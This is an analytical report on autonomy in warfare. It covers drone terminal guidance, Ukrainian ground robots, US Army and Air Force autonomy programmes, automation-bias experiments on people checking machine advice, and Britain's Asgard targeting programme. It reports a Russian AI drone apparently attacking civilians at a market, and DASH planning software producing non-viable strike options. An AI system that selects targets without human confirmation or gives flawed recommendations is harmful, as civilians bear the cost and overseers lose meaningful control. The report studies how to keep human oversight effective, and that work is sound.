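Guidance would cut the number of stray drones per hit from 5.7 at a 15 per cent hit rate to 0.33 at 75 per cent, a factor of about 17. If civilians live near the target, this reduction protects them, and a pilot who keeps manual control to the end may put them in more danger.

The comparison depends on whether the army uses the higher hit rate to launch fewer drones. Suppose it still launches 1,000. Strays fall from 850 to 250, but hits rise from 150 to 750. If pilots pick the wrong object 2 per cent of the time, wrong hits rise from 3 to 15. Most strays probably fall in fields, whereas a locked drone flies straight at whatever the pilot mistook for a target. Guidance is still likely to reduce civilian harm for each enemy vehicle destroyed if pilots choose carefully. The case for it is weaker when the software searches for targets itself, because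 it may aim at a civilian vehicle that no pilot would have picked.

### Documented errors and the Ukrainian position

The most serious reported cases involve the V2U. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, summarises Ukrainian press reports of attacks on crowds at a market. Bondar's 2026 report says that Russia keeps refining the drone despite the civilian casualties it has caused. The attacks may have resulted from recognition errors, or Russian crews may have sent the drones to places where they knew civilians gathered. Outsiders cannot easily tell which without an operator's log.

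The same lack of records makes it hard to know how often Ukrainian drones hit the wrong target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones without a link may leave no video or logs for investigators. The piloted drones that inspected the site of Kokhanovskyy's test could show dead soldiers, but probably not whether any were already wounded or trying to surrender when the attack came.

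Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment defended human control in comments to New Scientist, reported by Glavcom. He said his unit, which had no part in the test, always keeps an operator in the loop, and that Ukraine takes great care to avoid civilian deaths. Anthony King, a scholar at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

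Glavcom reports that the ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Holding complies with the ban, but searching complies only if someone confirms each target, and the accounts of the Hornet leave it unclear whether anyone does. The ministry's statement that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike" might be true in a looser sense, if choosing an area and a class of target counts as the decision. Kokhanovskyy says officials are already discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

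McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push aside human targeting. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI, according to the news site Censor.NET's *От навигации до поражения целей* (2026). Once a drone can recognise targets by itself, moving from holding a target the pilot picked to searching for one may take little more than a change of software and a new order. An army that wanted to stop at holding could require units to save the pilot's video up to the moment of lock. An inspector could then check whether a person had picked the target and what that person could see, though the recording would not show what happened after the link failed.

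## Ground robots: automating movement before automating fire

In Ukraine, strike drones can often finish an attack without a pilot, but uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) usually need a person to steer them all the way. Most UGVs carry supplies or wounded soldiers, so an army could let software drive them without letting it fire at anyone. But moving forces towards an enemy sometimes starts a fight.

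### Why driving is harder than flying

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) often meets ditches, stumps, wire and mud, and a single obstacle can end its mission, while a drone flying above the treetops has few obstacles to avoid. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that most UGVs use wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair, but that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop a vehicle.

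Remote operators also have trouble seeing where the vehicle is going. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, recalls in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that he once took nearly forty minutes to inch a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to piece the scene together. Self-driving software has the same low viewpoint and may struggle to tell tall grass from a rock. Off-road, it also lacks the road markings and traffic rules that guide robotaxis.

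Radio works badly near the ground. On perfectly flat, open land, the curve of the earth limits the line of sight between two aerials to roughly:

distance in km = 3.57 × (√height of one + √height of the other), with heights in metres

An aerial one metre up on the robot and another two metres up beside the operator have a line of sight of about 8.6 kilometres. A drone relaying the signal from 100 metres up extends that to about 39 kilometres. But a house or a bank of earth can block the signal at a much shorter distance, and losing the line of sight was the most common reason Rivero's missions failed. Jamming makes the problem worse.

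A ground robot also needs its link for longer than a drone does. RAND estimates that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses that zone in 17 minutes, but a robot at a walking pace of 4 km/h takes five hours. If the link drops once an hour on average, about a quarter of drones and nearly all robots will lose it on the way. A robot can at least stop and wait for the signal to return, but it is an easy target while stationary.

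Finally, ground robots work close to people. A supply robot drives up to soldiers who are trying to stay hidden, and it could easily run over a wounded man lying in long grass.

### Five tasks within manoeuvre

"Autonomous manoeuvre" covers at least five tasks. Progress in 2026 is uneven:

| Task | What it requires | How far software does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steering, braking and avoiding obstacles | Prototypes do it; operators in Ukraine mostly steer remotely |
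| Route choice | Picking a way that is passable and hidden | Software can suggest routes; people generally choose |
| Formation keeping | Holding distance and order among vehicles | Most practical in convoys; largely experimental in combat |
| Tactical positioning | Finding cover, a view and a field of fire | Mostly simulation and trials |
| Decision to attack | Judging whether to start a fight, and when | People decide in the well-documented cases |

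Driving depends mainly on the terrain, while the later tasks depend increasingly on what the enemy is doing, which maps don't show. Funding has gone to driving first. According to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, the US Army gave three companies about $15.5 million to fit self-driving software to infantry vehicles, with soldiers due to try the prototypes in May 2026. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27* reports that the Army also hopes to field its first self-driving heavy supply trucks in fiscal 2027 if the budget allows. Keeping formation is easier in a convoy because each truck can follow the one in front.

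There is less evidence about fighting formations. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some smaller drones against a human-controlled enemy. Over two weeks they learned to coordinate well, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. This is encouraging for small teams, but a brigade would need far more robots per soldier and would have to move them over real terrain.

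### What Ukraine's robots do, and who steers them

Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 UGVs to the front in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to Rivero. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives defence ministry figures of 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, most of them simple supply runs. Units earn points for each logged mission, which they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to record every trip. The fourfold rise in missions is still credible, because drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks.

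Robots handled 90 per cent of logistics in the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Robots also evacuate the wounded. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* describes the rescue of three injured soldiers stranded near the front for more than a month. People steer most of these vehicles remotely, though some have limited autonomous functions.

Self-driving software would free up relatively few people. If each of October's missions took three hours and needed two people throughout, they would take about 188,000 working hours, or the work of some 760 people on eight-hour shifts every day, across a 1,200-kilometre front. Keeping a robot moving when its link fails is probably the better reason to automate driving, at least until armies use many more robots.

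Attacks by robots are rarer, and people have steered those too. In December 2024, near Lyptsi in Kharkiv region, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of UGVs and first-person-view drones. The ground robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, notes that the vehicles needed human operators, although the attack is often called a robot-only assault. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), he counts it as an early experiment.

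In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, which its operators were steering. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a later visit to the brigade's robot unit, NC13, where operators were using game-style controllers to fire a ground robot's machine gun at a tree line. The deputy commander said at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots. As with strike drones, accepting a surrender depends on someone watching the video.

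By 2026, robots were taking part in attacks more often. RAND called the capture of a Russian position that spring a milestone, but warned against overstating its significance because UGVs were still mostly remotely operated. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes another action, north of Dobropillya, in which operators killed a five-man Russian squad with three aerial drones and two UGVs carrying machine guns.

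The largest test was Operation Vivaldi, a counter-offensive around Lyman by the Third Army Corps, to which NC13 belongs. The corps announced the end of the operation on 14 October and claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres. Robots cleared mines, carried supplies, fired grenade launchers and exploded inside Russian positions. Heavy drones dropped some of the robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines.

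Reports differ on whether those air-dropped robots drove themselves. UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) says they moved "independently", looked for targets and attacked them. But in London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*, the operators describe the missions as a "safari" and talk of "just driving around". That sounds like remote steering, and "independently" may only mean that no troops accompanied the robots.

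Two weeks after Vivaldi ended, 28 robots reportedly attacked near Lyman without infantry. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) lists 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal says people controlled them remotely. Russian sources claim to have spotted the robots and destroyed them with drones. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. Military correspondent David Axe treats the attack as confirmed and thinks it failed, though he says it is unclear from the Russian video whether any robot got close enough to attack.

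Russia also uses ground robots, but its losses are hard to estimate. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. Some of the 4,000 may have survived a hit, or units may have counted the same robot twice.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and its successors

The US Army began with a more expensive plan, the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, to build armoured robots that would scout and fight ahead of crewed vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *AUSA 2023* (2023) describes experiments in which soldiers in control vehicles operated robots in attack and defence and, as in Ukraine, did most of the steering themselves.

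The Army stopped the programme in 2025. Its leaders still liked the concept but objected to the price, because a drone costing about $800 could destroy a robot costing about $3 million. The Army was also looking for savings, and planned to shed $4.9 billion of older and "ineffective" equipment in fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*. By comparison, losing all 28 Ukrainian robots in the Lyman attack, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $840,000, less than a third of the price of one Robotic Combat Vehicle.

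The Army continued to pursue autonomous systems after the cancellation. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo that requires several kinds to be fielded by the end of fiscal 2028, in September 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists them as fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats, breaching systems, reconnaissance and target acquisition, and drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. The memo also creates an Army command for autonomous systems, separate from the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon plans for all the services.

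MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that three Army corps will test the new units first: III Corps an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company, V Corps a breaching company and I Corps a fires battery. Breaching means opening a lane through mines and obstacles, often under fire, and is among the most dangerous jobs in an attack. In July the Army chose four firms to build breaching prototypes, which it plans to assess in early 2027.

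"Autonomous combat vehicle" could mean a vehicle that drives itself while a soldier controls the gun, or one that also chooses where to fight. The first looks plausible by 2028, given the prototypes. The second would need rapid progress on tasks for which software has so far been used mainly in trials. The memo also sets the same deadline for fires and vehicles, which gives up the chance to automate movement first and learn from it. The Army usually loses only a truck when a self-driving supply truck takes a wrong turn, whereas an automated battery that selects the wrong target may kill bystanders.

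### Whether robots should make first contact

Troops often discover an enemy position when it opens fire on them, so it is better to send a robot ahead. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes the slogan "We should never again trade blood for first contact." In Kirichenko's *Metal goes first*, a Ukrainian commander makes the same point in the words of the title. Ukraine's General Staff says robotic systems have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. That figure may describe the best unit rather than the average, but even a much smaller reduction would matter to an army short of infantry.

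Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, doubts that technology will let armies win from a distance. *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), his paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that land wars are fights for territory, which an army has to take, clear of the enemy and hold, and that it takes a land force to defeat a land force. Sensors and long-range strikes work well against columns on open roads, as they did in Ukraine in early 2022. But troops under bombardment dig in or move into towns, where strikes are less effective, and the war becomes a slow one of attrition. Western-supplied rockets killed exposed Russian soldiers but did not win back Ukraine's land.

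Fox and the advocates of robots disagree less than this suggests. He objects to stand-off warfare, the attempt to win mainly with strikes from afar, but accepts that the land force could include robotic formations. He even wants mobile autonomous systems to attack well forward, before the enemy can settle into defensive positions. UGVs also address part of his objection, since one loaded with explosives can drive into the dugout where a soldier is sheltering from aerial drones.

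His argument is strongest on clearing and holding ground. The NC13 officers told Reuters that their robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can. One armed UGV reportedly held a fighting position for over a month, so a robot can deny the enemy a spot, but it can't search a cellar or guard prisoners. Vivaldi retook ground with robots supporting infantry, whereas the 28 robots near Lyman apparently took none. A single failed attack proves little, and the Russians may have seen it coming. Still, the record so far supports using robots for the first contact and soldiers for what follows. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) quotes a similar view of the soldiers' role from the US Army's new guide to warfare, that "only ground maneuver can seize what the enemy holds".

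### When an order to move is an order to fight

Suppose the brigade at the river crossing finishes its bridge and sends three robots to find a route inland. They drive themselves but cannot fire without permission. The software picks a road through a village because the road is firm and well hidden. Enemy troops in the houses shoot at the first robot, and the brigade's artillery fires back to cover the other two. A company of infantry is already following, and pushing on may now be safer for them than turning round on a narrow road under fire. A commander approved the artillery fire, but the software had already chosen the route that put the fight among houses.

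Breaching commits a force even sooner. The American sequence is to suppress the enemy, obscure his view, secure the area, reduce the obstacle and assault through it. Suppressing the enemy usually means shooting at him, so an order to send breaching robots into a defended minefield is usually also an order to open fire. Once vehicles are lined up in the cleared lane, they can't easily back out.

The duty of precaution applies to movement as well as targeting. A person choosing the route might accept a slower, muddier one to keep the fight out of a village. Route-planning software will do that only if someone has specified where civilians are and how much delay to accept for their safety. The same problem arises when software chooses where to position an armed robot, because parking it beside a farmhouse gives the enemy a reason to shell the farmhouse.

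Cheap robots could also make commanders more willing to start fights. An officer who would hesitate to send a platoon into a wood might send four robots to see what happens, and then need the platoon to finish the fight the robots started.

Armies could control robots' movement with phase lines, which commanders already draw on the map to control when units cross them. A robot could choose its own path behind a line, with a person on the loop, then stop at the line until a commander approved the crossing. Twelve robots crossing three lines in a day would need 36 approvals, or three hours at five minutes each, so one officer could give each crossing proper thought. The commander would also have to decide in advance what a robot does if it loses its link beyond the line. Stopping may lose the robot, turning back may lead the enemy to the troops behind it, and carrying on lets software decide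 how far the brigade goes into the fight.

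## Experiments on people who check or supervise machines

A commander who approves each crossing of a phase line protects the force only if he notices when a robot is about to make a mistake. The same goes for an officer who approves targets and an operator who holds a veto. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people notice machines' mistakes, and a few recent experiments use military tasks.

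### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Much of the research builds on Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and studied what happened when the program failed. Automation lowered people's situation awareness, their grasp of what was going on, and those with poor awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people were passively receiving information instead of working through it.

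The result fits Hawley's account of Patriot crews, who may have a minute to take over. It fits less well for an officer approving targets, where the usual failure is one wrong label from a program that otherwise seems to be working. The officer may fail to react at all, rather than react slowly.

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a simulated control task into four jobs: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different mixtures of human and machine control, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people performed best when the machine carried out the chosen option. After a failure, they recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the options themselves. On this evidence, an artillery battery could reasonably let software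 calculate its firing data, provided the crew still practises without it.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a military setting with a survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

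After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then keep their answer or switch. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

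The rate at which people switched after machine advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent around the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. Giving everyone in an army a short introduction to AI could therefore make them rely on it more.

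However, half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. A more useful measure is the share of switches that corrected an error. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Switching blindly would have given about 50 per cent. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the index.

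The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, when tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Many of those who followed bad advice were therefore giving up only a guess. Participants followed the well-tested human adviser most often, so they weren't especially deferential to machines.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched their answer to follow wrong advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against the guide.

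Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

This leaves out people who had made the same mistake before the algorithm spoke up for it. With only two possible answers, anyone who misidentified the aircraft already agreed with the wrong advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. If they were equally accurate in the later rounds, which is generous given the time limit, 100 wrong recommendations would turn out roughly like this:

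| What the person did | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Had already made the same mistake | 23 | 48 |
| Switched to the mistake | 8 | 18 |
| Kept the right answer | 69 | 34 |

On this rough estimate, cadets would let through 31 errors in 100, and 23 of those would come from their own misreading of the picture. To avoid those 23, they would need to get better at recognising aircraft, because training them to distrust software would not help.

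The cause of the cadets' advantage is unclear, and their figure is based on only 20 errors. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, were more positive about its benefits, worried more about its dangers, and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. In their regression, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so there is little support for the AI part of that explanation. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries.

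The experiment also tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice deserves trust. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a fighter pilot in an earlier test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them accept good advice.

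I doubt that these figures measure aversion. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so 236 cadets should have received machine advice about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9). The paper reports 516 trials, so it seems to include almost every case, even those in which the cadet already had the right answer and no reason to switch. If so, in many of the trials counted as rejection, the cadet already agreed with the algorithm.

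Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Those errors matter most at the "find" step, where software may discard hours of drone video that nobody will watch. Cadets in their early twenties may also behave differently from the sergeants and mid-career officers who staff a targeting cell, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with such people.

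### People and software making attack plans

The US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments of 2025 tested working crews against software. The experiments dealt mainly with air operations, but choosing a weapon for a target is much the same job that FIRESTORM did for army guns at Yuma.

The Air Force claimed that software in DASH-1 made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people working without it. For DASH-2, in July, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Crews without the tools took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. That is 400 times faster per option, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

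Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the programme, told reporters that September that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared seeker for a target under cloud. A checker needs some expertise to spot errors like this. Claude expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", though he blamed the errors partly on the two-week deadline.

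The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, was more positive and described the software as about as accurate as the crews. In one case, 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. This account and Claude's remark can both be true, because the crews made mistakes too.

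Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. Checking even ten options at that rate uses up most of the time saved, because it raises the software's total from eight seconds to more than ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the crew. Checking only the three options the software ranks highest would save more time, but then the ranking determines which options anyone sees.

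The figures that favour software come from DASH-3, a September experiment with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

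Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains much of the difference in an interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme:

- The 97 per cent belongs to the best of the tools. Claude had been talking about the software in DASH-2 generally.
- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Besides planning air strikes, crews had to investigate a strange radio signal and protect a warship that was adrift. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
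- The crews normally work on classified networks with real performance data. Here they had unclassified substitutes and about 20 pages of briefing material to absorb, and the organisers put them under stress on purpose.
- The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use.

The gap opened partly because the people did worse. If crews in DASH-2 were about as accurate as software that could score 70 per cent, then the people's 48 per cent was probably a fall, though the two experiments may not have marked plans in the same way. Weather also mattered less, because the simulation could not fully include it and the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that still ignored cloud when choosing an infrared weapon might therefore have scored well.

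Even after these allowances, the result is a serious argument for automation. In real wars, too, tired people face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, and as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." A commander with an hour to respond to something new would probably do better with the best tool than without it. The data would be harder to prepare in war, since the fighting would continue while a company reformatted the spreadsheets.

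The published scores do not measure how well people catch the software's mistakes. If three plans in 100 are bad, someone has to find them. Crews who produced unworkable plans half the time might struggle to do so, although it can be easier to see a flaw in somebody else's plan than to write a good one. A useful test would plant known errors in the machine's plans and count how many the crew removed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them that way is sensible if an officer has time to complete them.

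Later experiments have so far produced more evidence on speed than on error-catching. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports that a larger trial in May 2026 showed faster decisions, though analysis is still under way. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another event that collected data on workload. An Air Force researcher said afterwards that a good human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The Army's simulation with 13 soldiers and a group of robots found that workload stayed stable. But a supervisor may report a light workload either because the software is helping or because he has stopped checking it, and experimenters have to make the software fail to find out which.

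### What might reduce over-reliance

Kahn and colleagues find training the most promising remedy, but comparing cadets with civilians is not a trial of training, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. A proper trial would give a course to half of a group of similar soldiers and then test them all with planted errors. Hawley's experience suggests that the course should include practice on hard cases, and the cadets' results suggest that it should also teach people to do the task without the machine.

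Telling people how reliable the adviser is had mixed effects. In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. The "well-tested" adviser in their experiment was wrong as often as the other, so the label gave them no information about accuracy, but Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration. Relying on such a label would be reasonable in an army whose labels were accurate, but dangerous in one that approved software too quickly. A label for the whole system also doesn't show when its identification of a particular vehicle is uncertain.

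Explanations may not help either. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Crifasi wants commanders to have models that can explain their outputs, but a fluent explanation of a wrong label may leave a commander worse off than the drone video would.

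Both aircraft experiments had people answer before they saw the advice. That procedure might be a remedy, because it gives the person something to compare with the machine's answer. The experiments didn't measure how much it helps, since no group saw the advice first. A targeting program could use the same procedure by showing the raw video, asking what the object is and only then revealing the label. At ten seconds per target, 42 targets an hour would take seven minutes of one person's time.

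A forced delay instead stops people from clicking straight through. The closest evidence comes from the survey's harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft. Switching rose by three or four percentage points, but the design does not separate the effect of haste from that of a worse view. Extra time also helps only if people have something to examine. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds listening for a male voice would have learned very little more in five minutes, unless he also had the intelligence behind the name.

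An independent second review looks powerful on paper. If one reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, and a second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, then:

errors missed by both = *m* × *m*

With *m* at 31 per cent, as in the estimate for cadets, two reviewers who err independently would miss about 10 per cent. But reviewers who look at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case would still miss 31 per cent. The rate can get near 10 per cent only if the second reviewer has a different source of information and does not know what the first decided. Patriot batteries that agreed about a false missile track met neither condition.

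### Fear, fatigue, orders and rare errors

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and finishing it earned them a tiny bonus in a university course. DASH-3 put people under real time pressure, but not under fire. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command*, a conceptual chapter rather than an experiment, that some findings from civilian work with robots will not carry over to war. Soldiers suffer injuries, psychological stress and mental fatigue, and may have robots to control. A team leader may die, or a subordinate may lose touch with the team's purpose. Frightened or exhausted people might follow a machine more readily because thinking is hard, or ignore it because they trust only what they can see, and an army can't tell from the laboratory results which to expect.

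The cadets also had no superior demanding more targets. Israeli officers described that pressure, and commanders preparing the first strikes on Iran reportedly bypassed warnings because of it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. An actor could play an impatient superior, but volunteers could defy the actor without risking their careers.

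Rare errors are the hardest to study. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to field a targeting system that inaccurate. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' results may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch the errors of a good system, because those reviewers have good reason to stop checking.

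Suppose one nomination in 1,000 is wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each target checks 96 in an eight-hour shift and sees a wrong one about every ten shifts. Even a small sample of 20 errors would take about 20,000 reviews, or more than 200 shifts, and in a war nobody may find out which targets were wrong. An army could gather evidence on how well reviewers catch errors faster by planting known errors among ordinary targets during long exercises, without telling reviewers how many there are. The planted errors would have to be rare, because a reviewer who expects one in every batch will be more alert than one who has seen nothing wrong for a month.

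## Britain's Asgard programme and Digital Targeting Web

Planners will eventually ask why a person should look at every target if software is right almost every time, and the question has already come up in Britain. The Ministry of Defence there is building two connected programmes to speed up the kill chain. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. Asgard, the army's part of it, provides software for the step between sensing a target and striking it.

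### What the ministry is building

The web is a set of connected systems. In a hypothetical example from POST, Parliament's science office, a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The network tells a commander that a drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms where the tank is, and software picks the best weapon nearby. POST does not say who orders the shot in this example. In another, drones approach an island base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot down the drones.

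RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* traces the ambition behind the web to a British drive for "Network Enabled Capability" more than two decades ago. The government promised a first version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, a senior officer on the project, told DSEI, a London arms fair, that the first version would give priority to computing platforms for deployed forces and to links with Royal Air Force and Royal Navy networks. This is mostly infrastructure, so the ministry still has time to decide which targeting steps need a person.

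Asgard is further along. The ministry announced it in October 2024, and the army tried a prototype during NATO's Hedgehog exercise in Estonia in May 2025. *Killing By Code*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, collects accounts of the trial. Software from the American firm Anduril carried the data, and software from the German firm Helsing identified targets. A program called PRIISM then handled legal review, estimates of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. It is unclear how much of the legal review lawyers did themselves.

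In January 2026 the ministry named 26 firms for a four-year contract to develop the "Decide" part of Asgard. They include Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Deloitte, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The work falls into five lots: combining data; pre-trained models and automated workflows; applications; computing at the front; and services such as training.

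The government pledged more than £1 billion to the Digital Targeting Web, and the ministry has also described Asgard as backed by more than £1 billion. Since Asgard is part of the web, this is probably largely the same money. Drone Wars UK reports a value of £180 million to £216 million for the January contracts. £216 million is exactly £180 million plus 20 per cent VAT, so the two figures are probably the same sum before and after tax. Drone Wars UK also found signs that this might be the amount for each lot. At £180 million each, the five lots would total £900 million, leaving little of the £1 billion for anything else.

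### How much faster Asgard is

General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, told reporters in July 2025 that the digital targeting chain used to take "hours or even days" and now takes "seconds or minutes". That could describe a chain that is six times faster, if the time fell from one hour to ten minutes, or 8,640 times faster, if it fell from a day to ten seconds. Nobody can check the claim without start and finish times for individual targets, and it matters whether those times include a person considering the approval.

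The value of the saved time also depends on the weapon. In Estonia the army used the DART 250, a jet-powered attack drone that can fly 250 kilometres at a little over 400 km/h. At full range the flight takes up to:

250 km ÷ 400 km/h = 0.625 hours, or about 37 minutes

A five-minute human check before launch would lengthen that attack by about an eighth, which would hardly matter if the target were a bridge. If it were a howitzer that moves every five minutes, even an instant decision would come too late unless the drone could find the howitzer again on arrival. Skipping approval helps most when a target is about to move and a gun is close enough to hit it quickly.

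The ministry has talked of doubling the army's lethality through Asgard, and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a tenfold increase over ten years. These broader goals are even harder to measure, because the army could strike ten times as many targets without getting any closer to winning.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

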